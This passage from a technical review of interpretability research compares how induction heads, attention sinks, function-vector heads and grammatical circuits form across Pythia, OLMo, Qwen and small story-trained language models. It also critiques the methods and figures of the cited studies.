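| Pythia-410M | 11 | 3.7% | 0% | not reported |
| Pythia-1B | 3 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE | 4 | 4.80% | 0% | 1.30% |

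For the 124M model, Xu instead chose the six heads by how varied their outputs were during training, and three of them were previous-token heads. Ablating any one of the three real induction heads caused a drop of 5 to 10 percentage points, compared with at most one for each of the others.

Even the intact models usually failed this test, but they did far better than random guessing among thousands of tokens. In every model, a few heads were necessary for that success. The evidence that these heads matter more than others is weakest for OLMoE, where ablating random heads also removed most of the accuracy. But on ordinary web text, at positions where the next token had already appeared earlier in the text, ablating OLMoE's four induction heads reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as ablating random heads.

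The random control is also unreliable for Pythia-1B. In a version of the test that ablated 11 heads, the model's accuracy ranged from 0.65 to 36 per cent across nine random choices of heads. The highest figure is about nine times the intact model's accuracy, an increase Xu couldn't explain.

The number of induction heads doesn't increase steadily with model size, and it depends on the cut-off chosen. Two heads account for nearly all of the induction ability in OLMo 1B, while Pythia-1B loses almost all of it when six heads are removed and all of it when 11 are removed. These small numbers are compatible with the results of Tigges and colleagues, because Xu counted only heads with one strong attention pattern, while Tigges and colleagues counted every head and MLP needed for a whole task.

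Anyone applying the cut-off of 50 to a story model would need to use the same baseline as Xu's calculation, which must differ from the one in Xu's formula. The formula divides a head's attention to the target by an even share of attention across the text. With 256 tokens, that ratio can't exceed about 255, yet Xu reports ratios of up to about 100 million. The calculation probably used the attention measured at other positions as its baseline.

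### Previous-token heads in the same models

Induction needs previous-token heads to prepare the keys, and Xu's results support this in the three models with about a billion active parameters. Xu found eight or nine strong previous-token heads in each model, and ablating them reduced induction accuracy to zero in Pythia-1B and OLMo 1B, and to 0.3 per cent in OLMoE.

The control for this experiment is weaker than it looks. The accuracies after ablating random heads are identical to those in the induction experiment, which suggests that Xu reused the earlier controls. If so, the controls removed only three or four heads, not necessarily from the layers that contain the previous-token heads.

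Xu also found one exceptionally selective previous-token head in each of the 124M, 160M and 410M models, in a different layer each time, and suggests that language models regularly have one. But ablating only that head might miss part of the mechanism, as it would have in the 67M model from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*.

The 124M model was trained on one collection of web pages, then on about half a billion tokens from another, OpenWebText. The same five heads met the cut-off for induction heads before and after the change. But the two collections are similar, so this is only weak evidence about what would happen in a switch between children's stories and web pages.

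### Do 17 to 19 per cent of heads always specialise?

Xu also reports that a constant share of heads, 17 to 19 per cent, do identifiable specialised work. Xu bases this on a count of heads that strongly match one of six attention patterns, such as attending to the previous token. The count was 28 of 144 heads in the 124M model, 27 of 144 in Pythia-160M, and 65 of 384 in Pythia-410M.

Most of this agreement comes from the method. Xu classified only the 30 top-ranked heads in each of the two smaller models and the top 80 in Pythia-410M, which is 20.8 per cent of the heads in each model, so no model could have scored above 20.8 per cent. If most of the top-ranked heads match some pattern, the results will be similar whatever the models are like.

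A second method avoids this problem by counting the heads that attend to the induction target more than to nearly all randomly chosen targets. The share of such heads was 18.1 per cent in Pythia-160M and 18.5 per cent in Pythia-410M, but it was 25.8 per cent in Pythia-1B, 4.7 per cent in OLMo 1B and 27.3 per cent in OLMoE, so it is not constant across larger models. Xu describes the range of model sizes as eightfold, but the models that support the figure have between 124 and 410 million parameters, a range of little more than threefold.

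### The missing induction test for story models

Xu writes in the abstract that a small induction circuit is necessary in every model tested, but the paper doesn't show such a circuit in a story model. Xu judged the 51M story model too small for the induction test to tell its heads apart, and used the task of retrieving a codeword instead. Xu compares the heads that retrieve the codeword to induction heads, but in seed s42 these heads are in the first layer, where no previous-token head can have prepared the keys.

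Size may not have been the obstacle to induction heads in Xu's story model. Aoyama and colleagues found them in a model with only two layers and almost the same total number of parameters. Outside the embeddings, their model is smaller, with about 14 million parameters compared with about 25 million in Xu's.

The choice of test tokens could be a bigger problem. Xu drew them from the first 10,000 entries in the vocabulary, many of which probably appear rarely or never in children's stories. A story model would have poor embeddings for such tokens and could fail the test even with a working induction head. The original TinyStories models have the same problem on a larger scale, because most of their vocabulary went unused in training.

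Nobody seems to have published a standard induction test of a model trained on TinyStories or SimpleStories. The closest evidence is Eldan and Li's one-layer story model, which had heads that attended a fixed number of tokens back. These resemble previous-token heads, but the usual induction circuit needs more than one layer.

Induction heads will probably form in deeper story models. In Aoyama and colleagues' experiments, web-text models did not form them when the texts were 16 tokens or shorter, or when too few texts contained repeated word pairs. Children's stories are much longer and often repeat names and phrases. If batches contained 16 texts of 512 tokens, the formula predicts that induction would start at about 35 million tokens, a small fraction of SimpleStories. A researcher could test this with little compute by repeating random sequences of tokens that are common in the stories,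 looking for heads with high scores, and ablating them.

### Sentences with a gap

A tiny story model should have its best chance of matching larger models in grammar. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, studied how larger models handle filler-gap sentences. In "The man knows who the teacher liked", the word "who" is the object of "liked", so the sentence can end after the verb. If "that" replaces "who", the verb still needs an object, such as "him". Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after the verb the gap.

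Kumon and Yanaka built pairs of sentences like these for seven constructions, including embedded questions, relative clauses and clefts ("It was the man that the boss scared"). They copied the activations of one part of the model from one sentence into the other and measured how much the prediction changed. In Pythia-1B, the same three attention heads, two in the eighth layer and one in the tenth, had large effects across the constructions. These heads carry information about the filler to the verb. Sentences about capital cities, with a similar distance between the important words, produced a different pattern.

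The team also strengthened the three heads' outputs by up to 50 per cent and tested the model on BLiMP, a benchmark that pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones. Accuracy on filler-gap sentences rose or stayed the same, including on types the team hadn't used to find the heads. Accuracy also improved on subject–verb agreement when other words came between the subject and the verb. The heads may therefore track sentence structure more generally.

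Pythia-2.8B, Pythia-6.9B and Google's Gemma 3 models with 1 and 12 billion parameters also used a shared mechanism for the different constructions. Models with more layers handled the sentences in earlier layers. Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B, which have the same number of layers but different widths, showed similar patterns, so depth seems to affect where the sentences are handled more than width does.

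Words such as "any" and "ever", however, usually need a suitable context, such as a negative or a question. Kumon and Yanaka found no single mechanism shared across eight constructions with such words, perhaps because the model must combine sentence structure with meaning.

How often a construction occurs also affects when the mechanism forms. Pythia-1B's processing of embedded questions was close to its final state after 4,000 training steps. Its processing of pseudo-clefts, which begin with phrases such as "Who the dancer is listening to is", had still not reached its final state after 10,000 steps. Pseudo-clefts are about 15 times rarer than embedded questions in a sample of English. A story model might therefore learn the mechanism only for some constructions, depending on which ones its stories contain.

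The filler-gap study directly compares sizes within Pythia, but its smallest model has a billion parameters and none was trained on stories. Tigges and colleagues study subject–verb agreement in models as small as 70 million parameters, but describe the mechanism in much less detail. SimpleStories would be a good dataset for extending the filler-gap study, because some of the prompts used to generate it ask for relative clauses.

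### Transferring features between Pythia sizes

Models can also share features, whether or not they share circuits. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tested this by translating the residual stream of Pythia-70M into that of Pythia-160M. If $h_{70}$ is the smaller model's stream after three layers and $h_{160}$ is the larger model's after four, they learned a matrix $P$ and a vector $b$ such that

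$$h_{160} \approx P\,h_{70} + b.$$

They learned a similar map in the other direction. Such maps can rotate, stretch and shift the activations, but they can't compute new features from combinations of old ones the way an MLP can. If the translation works, the two models must represent much of the same information in similar ways.

To test the translation, Chen and colleagues ran the first part of one model, translated its stream, and let the other model finish the prediction:

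| Start and finish | Loss | Finishing model's own loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M | 3.99 | 3.14 |
| Pythia-160M to Pythia-70M | 4.21 | 3.60 |
| GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium | 3.08 | 2.77 |
| GPT-2 medium to GPT-2 small | 3.35 | 3.07 |

Chen and colleagues consider these results close to the original performance. That description is fair for GPT-2, where starting in the small model and finishing in the medium one works about as well as using the small model throughout. The Pythia results are weaker because both combinations predict text worse than Pythia-70M does alone.

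Translating Pythia-160M's residual stream from 768 dimensions down to Pythia-70M's 512 and back again raised the larger model's loss only from 3.14 to 3.29. The test doesn't run any of Pythia-70M's layers, so it mainly shows that most of what Pythia-160M needs at that point fits into 512 dimensions.

The maps can also transfer a sparse autoencoder from the smaller model to the larger one. A transferred autoencoder worked worse than one trained on the larger model, but it was a useful starting point for further training. With that training, it reached about 90 per cent explained variance, a measure of how well it reconstructs the activations, using 30 to 50 per cent less computation than training from scratch, even counting the computation needed to learn the maps. For small autoencoders, learning the maps took more computation than the transfer saved.

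Simple classifiers also transferred well from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M. Chen and colleagues trained them to detect properties of a text from Pythia-70M's activations, then applied them to translated activations from Pythia-160M. Across eight datasets, they were on average about as accurate as classifiers trained directly on Pythia-160M's activations.

To see which features transfer best, Chen and colleagues had another language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content. They classed features that stayed active in all the versions as structural, such as one for the last comma in a list, and the others as semantic, such as one for food. They ran this analysis only on GPT-2, transferring features from the small model to the medium one. Structural features transferred more consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly. They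 suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mainly for increasingly specific meanings.

This is encouraging for story models, which should learn more about sentence structure than about specialised subjects. But the evidence is indirect, because the two models in each pair tested shared the same training text and tokenizer. SimpleStories-5M and Pythia-31M would be a natural pair to try next because they have the same depth and width. Their tokenizers differ, so a researcher would first have to match positions in the two models, for example by comparing them only at the ends of words.

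## Which mechanisms appear or change only at larger sizes?

A mechanism can appear at every size but matter far less in large models than in small ones. Induction heads are the clearest example. In Pythia-70M, they are about as important as any other known kind of head for learning a task from examples in the prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, that ability depends mostly on a different kind of head. Someone who studied only tiny models would therefore overestimate the importance of induction heads in larger ones. These findings come from models trained on ordinary text, so they are only indirect evidence about models trained on stories.

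### Two kinds of head for learning from examples

Suppose a prompt reads "hot: cold, big: small, wet:". The answer, "dry", isn't in the prompt, so a head that copies earlier tokens can't supply it. The model has to recognise that the task is to give opposites. Function-vector heads carry a compact representation of such a task. Adding their average output to the residual stream can make a model perform the task even when the examples in the prompt are useless.

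Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. They gave every head two scores. The induction score comes from the usual test with repeated random tokens and is the average attention that a head pays to the token an induction head should attend to. The function-vector score takes more steps:

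1. Average the head's output over many prompts for one task, each with ten worked examples.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that they no longer show the task.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, but replace the head's output with the average from step 1.
4. Measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

If $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt, $y$ the correct answer and $\bar a$ the head's average output on the task, the score is

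$$S = P(y \mid \tilde p,\; a := \bar a) - P(y \mid \tilde p).$$

Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2 per cent of heads by induction score and the top 2 per cent by function-vector score. The two groups shared no heads in seven of the 12 models and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the others. But in most models, the function-vector heads still ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so ablating a model's induction heads could also remove some of its function-vector ability. To separate the two effects, they ablated induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and vice versa.

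### How the balance shifts with size

In models above a billion parameters, ablating induction heads in this way reduced accuracy on 19 tasks about as little as ablating random heads did. Ablating function-vector heads reduced it substantially, and the gap widened as models grew. In Pythia-70M, ablating induction heads and ablating function-vector heads had similar effects.

The Pythia results directly compare model sizes trained on the same text, but the comparison has limits. Pythia-70M has only 48 heads, so its top 2 per cent is a single head. A small model that solves few of the tasks also has less accuracy to lose. In addition, Yin and Steinhardt chose function-vector heads by their effect on answers, but induction heads by where they attend. They tested the ablations on different tasks from those used for scoring, but heads chosen for helping with some tasks are likely to help with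 similar ones. This way of choosing heads could exaggerate the advantage of function-vector heads, though it doesn't obviously explain why the advantage grows with size.

The result also depends on how learning from context is measured. Olsson and colleagues had measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the gap shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, ablating either kind had little more effect than ablating random heads. Yin and Steinhardt think the difference in measures explains much of why earlier work attributed learning from context to induction heads.

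Function-vector scores do not rise steadily with size. They are very low in Pythia-70M, which may be too small to form such heads. But they are also very low in Llama 2 7B, so a low score alone doesn't show that a model is too small. The strongest individual heads were in Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B, whose heads have 256 and 128 dimensions, while other models of similar size have heads with 64 to 80 dimensions. Head width may therefore matter as well as model size. The heads in Xu's 51M story model have only 32 dimensions.

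### Induction heads that change jobs

Yin and Steinhardt examined eight checkpoints of each Pythia model and found that induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. They found no head that changed in the other direction.

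Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism, but some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Another possibility is that the heads that change during training perform both functions, and their induction scores fall because they split their attention between the two. But ablating function-vector heads with low induction scores still harms performance a lot, which is hard to explain if the function-vector mechanism relies on induction. Yin and Steinhardt propose removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still form.

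Step 16,000 is about 34 billion tokens, roughly 75 times the number of words in the English SimpleStories collection. A story model might therefore lack function-vector heads because it has too few parameters or because it was trained on too little text. Children's stories also rarely contain lists of worked examples, so the heads might not help the model even if it could form them.

### Attention sinks by size

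A head's attention weights must add up to one, so the head has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. Many heads put most of their attention on the first token, whatever it is, a pattern called an attention sink. The first token's value vector is usually small, so attending to it adds little to the residual stream.

Gu, Pang and colleagues tested this explanation in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) by replacing the usual attention formula with one whose weights need not add up to one. They counted a head as a sink if it put more than 0.3 of its attention on the first token, on average over a 64-token text. The change cut the share of heads that were sinks from 18 per cent to under 1 per cent in a model with 60 million parameters outside the embeddings, and from 45 to 2.5 per cent in a model with a billion. Both models predicted text about as well as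 before.

Xu counted sinks differently. A head is a sink if attention to the first token is the strongest of six attention patterns and at least 30 times a baseline. The two counts can't be compared directly, so the table lists them separately. Xu then followed three of the same models through training in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026).

| Model | Heads that are sinks | Count used |
|---|---|---|
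| 60M model (Pile) | 18% | Gu and colleagues |
| 1B model | 45% | Gu and colleagues |
| GPT2-XL, 1.5B | 77% | Gu and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B | 99% | Gu and colleagues |
| GPT-2 design, 124M | 20% | Xu |
| Pythia-410M | at least 70% | Xu |
| Pythia-1B | 58% | Xu |
| OLMo 1B | 81% | Xu |
| OLMoE, 7B (1B active) | 76% | Xu |

Larger models usually have more sinks, but size is not the only cause. In the main text, Gu and colleagues report a clear increase with size only within the Pythia family. Even there, Xu's count is higher for Pythia-410M than for Pythia-1B, perhaps because the smaller model has 24 layers and the larger has 16. Training settings also matter. In the 60M model, increasing weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the share of sinks from 18 to 41 per cent, almost as high as in the billion-parameter model.

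### Sinks by training stage

The stage of training can matter more than size. Xu found almost no sinks in OLMo 1B after 52 billion tokens, but the share reached 7 per cent after 117 billion and 70 per cent after 264 billion. In Pythia-1B, the share rose more gradually, from 11 per cent after 6 billion tokens to 46 per cent after 80 billion. OLMoE also changed gradually, although its training data was similar to OLMo 1B's.

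Xu concludes that induction forms well before sinks in the two OLMo models, after 10 to 20 times fewer tokens. This ratio exaggerates the gap because it compares when the first three induction heads appear with when half of all heads are sinks. OLMoE already had three induction heads at its first available checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, and 10 per cent of its heads were sinks by 41 billion, only about twice as many tokens.

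None of the three models had a sink in its first two layers at any checkpoint, and Pythia-1B had none in its first four. Sinks first appeared in the middle layers. Xu calls their absence from the first two layers an architectural property, though three models with one seed each are limited evidence. If the pattern holds in small models, a four-layer story model could form sinks in at most two layers.

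### Sinks below 50 million parameters

Attention sinks also occur in small models. Gu and colleagues found them in Pythia-14M. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, measured them in eight-layer models with about one million parameters. Changing only what these models were trained to predict removed almost all of the sink.

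The same experiment shows that tiny models can miss an effect found in larger ones. Earlier researchers had added a gate to each attention head so that the head could output nothing when it found nothing useful. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the gate reduced the share of attention on the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent. Rizwan and colleagues did not see this reduction in their tiny models, so anyone who had tested gates only at that size might have dismissed them.

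None of these studies counts attention sinks in a story model. The closest evidence is from Xu, who suggests that early in training the codeword heads in one 51M-parameter story model attended by default to either the first token or the most recent one, but did not measure which.

Too little training text could also prevent sinks from forming in story models. When Gu and colleagues trained the 60M model on smaller samples of the Pile, from 5 billion tokens down to 50 million, for the same number of steps, the sinks disappeared. The English SimpleStories collection falls within that range, so even a large model trained only on it might have few sinks.

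### How sinks hide other mechanisms

Attention sinks make circuits harder to find because a head can be a sink on most texts and do something else on certain inputs. In Pythia-410M, Xu found a head whose attention was 287 times the baseline to the first token and 124 times the baseline to the induction target. Labelling each head by its strongest pattern would classify this one as a sink, but ablating it alone halved the model's accuracy on induction.

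Ranking heads by how varied their outputs are doesn't solve the problem. Ablating the top six heads on this measure reduced Pythia-410M's induction accuracy by only 43 per cent. Xu had to check all 384 heads for the induction pattern, including those where another pattern was stronger, to find the 11 whose removal eliminated induction. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), a companion paper on more complex tasks, reports the same problem in models with about a billion parameters, where general-purpose heads in the first two layers dominate the ranking. A search method that works on a tiny model with few sinks could therefore fail on a larger one that has the same mechanism.

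Some induction heads also turn into attention sinks. In Pythia-1B, ablating three such heads early in training reduced induction accuracy by 10.2 percentage points. By the end of training, all three were sinks, and ablating them no longer reduced accuracy. Xu compared each result with ablations of random heads. In OLMoE, two strong induction heads instead began attending to earlier copies of the current token. One of them still mattered for induction at the end of training, because detecting a repetition is part of the mechanism.

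Only about a third of the heads in either the early or the final induction circuit were in both. By contrast, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) describes induction heads in a 14M model that kept their role throughout training. Heads may change roles more often in larger models, but the two studies used different methods, and the observation about the 14M model is preliminary.

Xu counted sinks on random tokens and tested the former induction heads only on induction. Random tokens contain little grammar and few recognisable tasks, so a head specialised for either could look like a sink. Xu's six patterns also don't include function-vector heads, so some of the heads that seem to have become inactive may have become function-vector heads.

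### Copying a name before learning to suppress it

Some mechanisms form in stages, so a model can appear to lack one when it has learned only the first part. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) found an example in *Copying Before Suppression*, using the sentence where John gives Mary a drink. They measured how often a model scores the correct name above the repeated one, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Pythia-160M fell to 32 per cent early in training and then recovered to near-perfect accuracy, while its general ability to predict text improved throughout. Nine other training runs of the same size also fell below chance, to 28 per cent on average.

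At the low point, some attention heads already copy the repeated name to the end of the sentence. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of each of these heads with its average output on prompts without a repeated name, and the preference for the wrong name weakened. When they changed the name the heads read at its first mention, the heads promoted the new name instead. This is good evidence that the heads copy names rather than raising the wrong answer's score for some other reason.

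The mechanism that lowers the repeated name's score develops later. In the fully trained Pythia-160M, one head causes much of the reduction and puts 93 per cent of its attention on the second "John". That share is less than 1 per cent at the low point and 85 per cent a thousand training steps later.

Dahiya and Blondin then copied only the mature head's parameters into the early model. This closed 35 per cent of the gap between the early and final models' preference for the correct name. The same change closed 68 per cent in Pythia-410M and 41 per cent in Pythia-1B, so the effect doesn't grow steadily with size. Other heads must contribute too, because replacing the mature head's output with its average still left accuracy between 78 and 99 per cent.

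They worked out this account in detail only for those three sizes. At other sizes, they tested whether information about the repeated name does harm early on:

| Pythia size | What they changed at the low point | Copying and suppressing heads identified? |
|---|---|---|
| 70M and 1.4B | Output of the first MLP | No |
| 160M, 410M and 1B | Outputs, inputs and parameters of particular heads | Yes |
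| 2.8B | The second mention of the name in the prompt | No |
| 6.9B and 12B | The residual stream at the second mention | No |

Each change made the model favour the correct name more. In the three largest models, the same change had the opposite effect at the end of training, so the information had become useful. Similar reversals occurred in two GPT-2 models and OLMo 1B. These reversals fit the account, but other mechanisms could also produce them.

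The early failure occurs in models across the range of 70 million to 12 billion parameters, so it depends more on the stage of training than on size. Size may still affect whether a model overcomes it, since Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia-70M never learned the task. A tiny story model that prefers "John" may likewise have learned to copy but not to suppress. Checkpoints from its training would help to distinguish this possibility from the model having no relevant mechanism.

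### Does the type of attention matter more than size?

Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that attention type is a better predictor than parameter count of how concentrated a model's circuits are. In standard attention, which Pythia uses, every head computes its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, which Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models use, several query heads share one set of keys and values. This saves memory, and many current models use it or something similar.

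Venkatesh ablated heads one after another until a model lost 80 per cent of its performance. The three tasks were choosing the right name in sentences like the one about John and Mary, induction on random tokens, and recalling facts such as the capital of France. For each model family, the table includes only facts that all three models know.

| Model | Ablations for names | Ablations for induction | Ablations for facts |
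|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The model families differ greatly, and in Pythia the count for names doesn't increase with size. Tigges and colleagues found that larger Pythia models have larger circuits, but they counted the parts needed to keep a task working, and a large circuit can still fail when a few of its parts are missing.

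However, one ablation disables more heads in Qwen than in Pythia. Venkatesh notes in the appendix that switching off one shared set of values in a Qwen model disables all six or seven query heads that use it. The single ablation needed for names in Qwen therefore disables more heads than the two to five needed in Pythia. For induction, the Qwen counts correspond to as many as 14, 36 and 42 query heads, so Qwen's advantage largely disappears. Only the difference for facts is too large for this to explain.

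The result for facts also has problems. The number of ablations needed for Qwen2.5-0.5B is eight in the text but one in the table. For Pythia-6.9B, the number falls from 93 to 4 when the test uses all the facts the model can recall, so it depends heavily on the choice of facts. In the two larger Qwen models, the single ablation that destroys factual recall disables the same group of first-layer heads as the one that destroys name choice. These heads may do early processing that both tasks need rather than form a circuit for either. Measuring how much the ablation harms ordinary text prediction would help check this.

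Pythia-160M probably has induction heads, but they are too weak to produce good predictions on random tokens. Venkatesh reports that the model has no working induction circuit, because it predicted repeated tokens worse than random guessing would. But one of its heads put 67 per cent of its attention on the induction target, and Xu found that ablating two heads removed almost all of the model's limited accuracy on a similar test.

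Even with a fairer count, comparing Pythia with Qwen2.5 couldn't isolate the effect of attention type. Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in their training data, tokenizers and training methods. The prompts for facts differed too: Qwen got questions and answers, while Pythia got unfinished sentences. The experiments on sinks better support the broader point that size alone doesn't determine how a model works. In those experiments, changing only the attention formula or the weight decay had a large effect.

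A fair test would train pairs of models that differ only in the type of attention, with several seeds of each. This would take little compute with tiny story models, but the result would then need checking at larger sizes, as the failed test of gates shows.

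## Is it size or training text that decides which mechanisms form?

Tiny story models differ from the Pythia models in both size and training text, so separating the two effects takes four kinds of model, one for each combination of size and text type. In the table, a small model has up to about 50 million parameters outside the embeddings, and natural text is text that nobody simplified for training, including the code and markup in the Pile.

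| | Simple stories | Natural text |
|---|---|---|
| Small | The TinyStories and SimpleStories models | Pythia-14M, 31M and 70M; a two-layer model with 3 million parameters; the 67M model from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* |
| Larger | Karpathy's 110M model; the largest *Spectral Reach* model, with 134M | Pythia-160M to 12B, OLMo, Llama |

Comparing two models in the same row changes the text, and comparing two in the same column changes the size.

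The two effects may also interact. If $m$ is some measurement, such as a model's highest induction score, the interaction is

$$I = (m_{\text{larger, natural}} - m_{\text{small, natural}}) - (m_{\text{larger, simple}} - m_{\text{small, simple}}).$$

Extra size has the same effect on either text when $I$ is zero; otherwise, its effect depends on the text. For example, extra parameters might help a model form a mechanism only if that mechanism is useful for predicting its training text.

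Larger models trained on stories exist, but nobody seems to have published a search for particular attention heads in them. The evidence therefore comes from studies that cover only some combinations of model size and training text, or that vary the text in some other way.

### Induction heads in a 3-million-parameter model

The most useful control is the 3-million-parameter model trained on part of the Pile, which has two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, divided its training into stages:

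| Training steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | Common phrases of three or four tokens, using information about position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads began to form in the first layer |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed in the second layer |

They found no further significant changes up to the end of training at 50,000 steps. Other seeds produced similar stages.

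The circuit has two previous-token heads and two induction heads, which they identified partly by where the heads attend, using scores for attention to the previous token and for prefix matching. They also measured how much the later heads read from the same directions that the earlier heads write to, since an induction head has to use a previous-token head's output.

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, picked out the same circuit without using attention patterns. They made many small random changes to the weights of one head at a time, mostly changes that barely affected the model's average loss. They then checked whether the changes that made the model worse in general also made it worse at predicting a particular token. For head $C$ and token $y$ in context $x$, the score is

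$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(\Delta L_C,\; \ell_{xy} - L\big),$$

where $\Delta L_C$ is the rise in average loss from changing only that head, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on the token, and $L$ is the average loss. A negative score suggests that the head helps to predict the token.

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) tested these scores on repeated pairs of tokens in which the second token normally follows the first no more than 5 per cent of the time. This rule excludes pairs like "once upon", which a model can complete without using the earlier occurrence. They found that the heads in the induction circuit had a distinctive pattern of scores on the repeated pairs in all four seeds.

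Little of the pattern is distinctive. A single component, mostly reflecting tokens that all the heads promote or suppress together, accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the first layer and 99 per cent in the second. The scores also barely correlate with the effects of ablation, so they add to that evidence but can't replace it.

A model this small can form previous-token and induction heads, so if a story model with the same design lacked them, size couldn't be the reason. The cause would have to be the story model's training text, tokenizer or training method. The tokenizer should be easy to rule out, because the 3M model already uses GPT-2's tokenizer cut to 5,000 tokens, following Eldan and Li's approach for TinyStories.

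Pythia-14M, another useful control, forms induction heads with only 1.2 million parameters outside the embeddings. SimpleStories-1.25M has the same width and number of heads per layer, but four layers instead of six.

### A mechanism for counting spaces

The 3M model also contains a structure that training on stories would probably not produce. Wang and colleagues mapped tokens by their scores across all 16 heads, placing tokens with similar scores close together. Spaces, line breaks and tabs formed a separate group that grew during training, and the model seems to keep count of them.

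A count like this is useful in code and tables, which often contain long runs of spaces. Children's stories have almost none, so even a very large model trained on them would gain little from learning it. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the tokenizer, which often makes a space its own token.

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) finds that attention heads in the same models start out alike and then develop differently. The paper suggests that structure in the training text drives this specialisation. Hoogland and colleagues also warn that models trained on other data may develop differently. But all the 3M models learned from the same text, so comparing them can't show how much a change of text would matter.

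### A theory of what a model learns first

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, proved a more precise link between text and weights. They studied transformers with attention but no MLPs. Early in training, the weights of such a model are close to combinations of three statistics that anyone can compute by counting words:

- The bigram statistic measures how often one token directly follows another, as "truck" follows "red".
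- The interchangeability statistic measures how similar the words before two tokens are. It is high for "happy" and "sad".
- The context statistic measures how often one token appears anywhere before another, as "pond" does before "fish".

For a current token $i$ and next token $j$, the bigram statistic is

$$\bar B_{ij} = P(i)\,P(j \mid i) - \frac{P(i)}{|V|},$$

where $P(i)$ is the share of all tokens that are $i$, $P(j \mid i)$ is how often $j$ comes next after $i$, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary.

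The formula follows from the first step of training. A model whose weights are all zero gives every token the same probability, $1/|V|$. The first update raises the score of each next token in proportion to how far its real frequency exceeds that equal share. Common current tokens count for more because they supply more examples. After $s$ steps at learning rate $\eta$ (the size of each step), the output matrix is therefore approximately

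$$W_O \approx s\,\eta\,\bar B.$$

The value matrices, which determine what attention moves, can change only once the output matrix is no longer zero, so they start changing at the second step. The weights that determine where heads attend start changing at the third. This order is consistent with the 3M Pile model, which learned bigrams long before it had induction heads.

The theorem has strict conditions. The weights must start at or very near zero, and every update must use the whole dataset and the same learning rate. If the model has $L$ layers and reads texts of $T$ tokens, it also requires

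$$L \le \frac{\sqrt T}{4}, \qquad \eta \ge \frac1T, \qquad s \le \frac1\eta \min\!\left(\frac{5}{8\sqrt T},\, \frac{1}{12L}\right).$$

Im and colleagues tested a three-layer model on 200-token texts with a learning rate of 0.005. With these settings, the last condition limits the guarantee to the first five training steps.

### "Once upon" and "deep breath"

Finke and colleagues' phrase counts make it possible to estimate this statistic for both story datasets. The phrase "once upon a time" appears in 59.38 per cent of TinyStories stories, which average 175.4 words. If each of these stories contains it once, then

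$$P(\text{once})\,P(\text{upon} \mid \text{once}) \approx \frac{0.5938}{175.4} \approx 0.0034.$$

If "once" appears nowhere else, the term to subtract is its frequency of 0.0034 divided by a vocabulary of 3,000 words, or about 0.000001, which is negligible.

In SimpleStories, 7.49 per cent of stories contain "took a deep breath" and 2.98 per cent contain "with a deep breath". The stories average 224.6 words, so for "deep" followed by "breath" the estimate is

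$$\frac{0.0749 + 0.0298}{224.6} \approx 0.00047.$$

Both estimates are slightly rough because they count words rather than tokens and omit other phrases containing the same pair. Still, the theory predicts that the link from "once" to "upon" in a TinyStories model would at first be about seven times as strong as the link from "deep" to "breath" in a SimpleStories model trained the same way.

The prediction doesn't depend on the size of either model, partly because the theory's weight matrices have a row and a column for every token, which always leaves room for every pair. A real model with a width of 128 has to represent thousands of tokens in 128 dimensions, so the theory can't show which associations a model would lose by being small.

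Frequency alone doesn't determine how strongly a fully trained model links two tokens. In the bigram table that Finke and colleagues computed for one TinyStories model, the link from "prov" to "ided" is stronger than the link from "once" to "upon", although "once upon" must be far more common. With enough training, a model also learns rare pairs in which the second token almost always follows the first.

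### How well the theory fits real weights

Im and colleagues trained their three-layer model on TinyStories, using only the 3,000 most common words. They measured the cosine similarity between its weights and the predicted ones. At a learning rate of 0.005, the similarity never fell below 0.998 in the first 100 passes through the data. This is much better than the theorem guarantees, since the guarantee covers only the first five steps.

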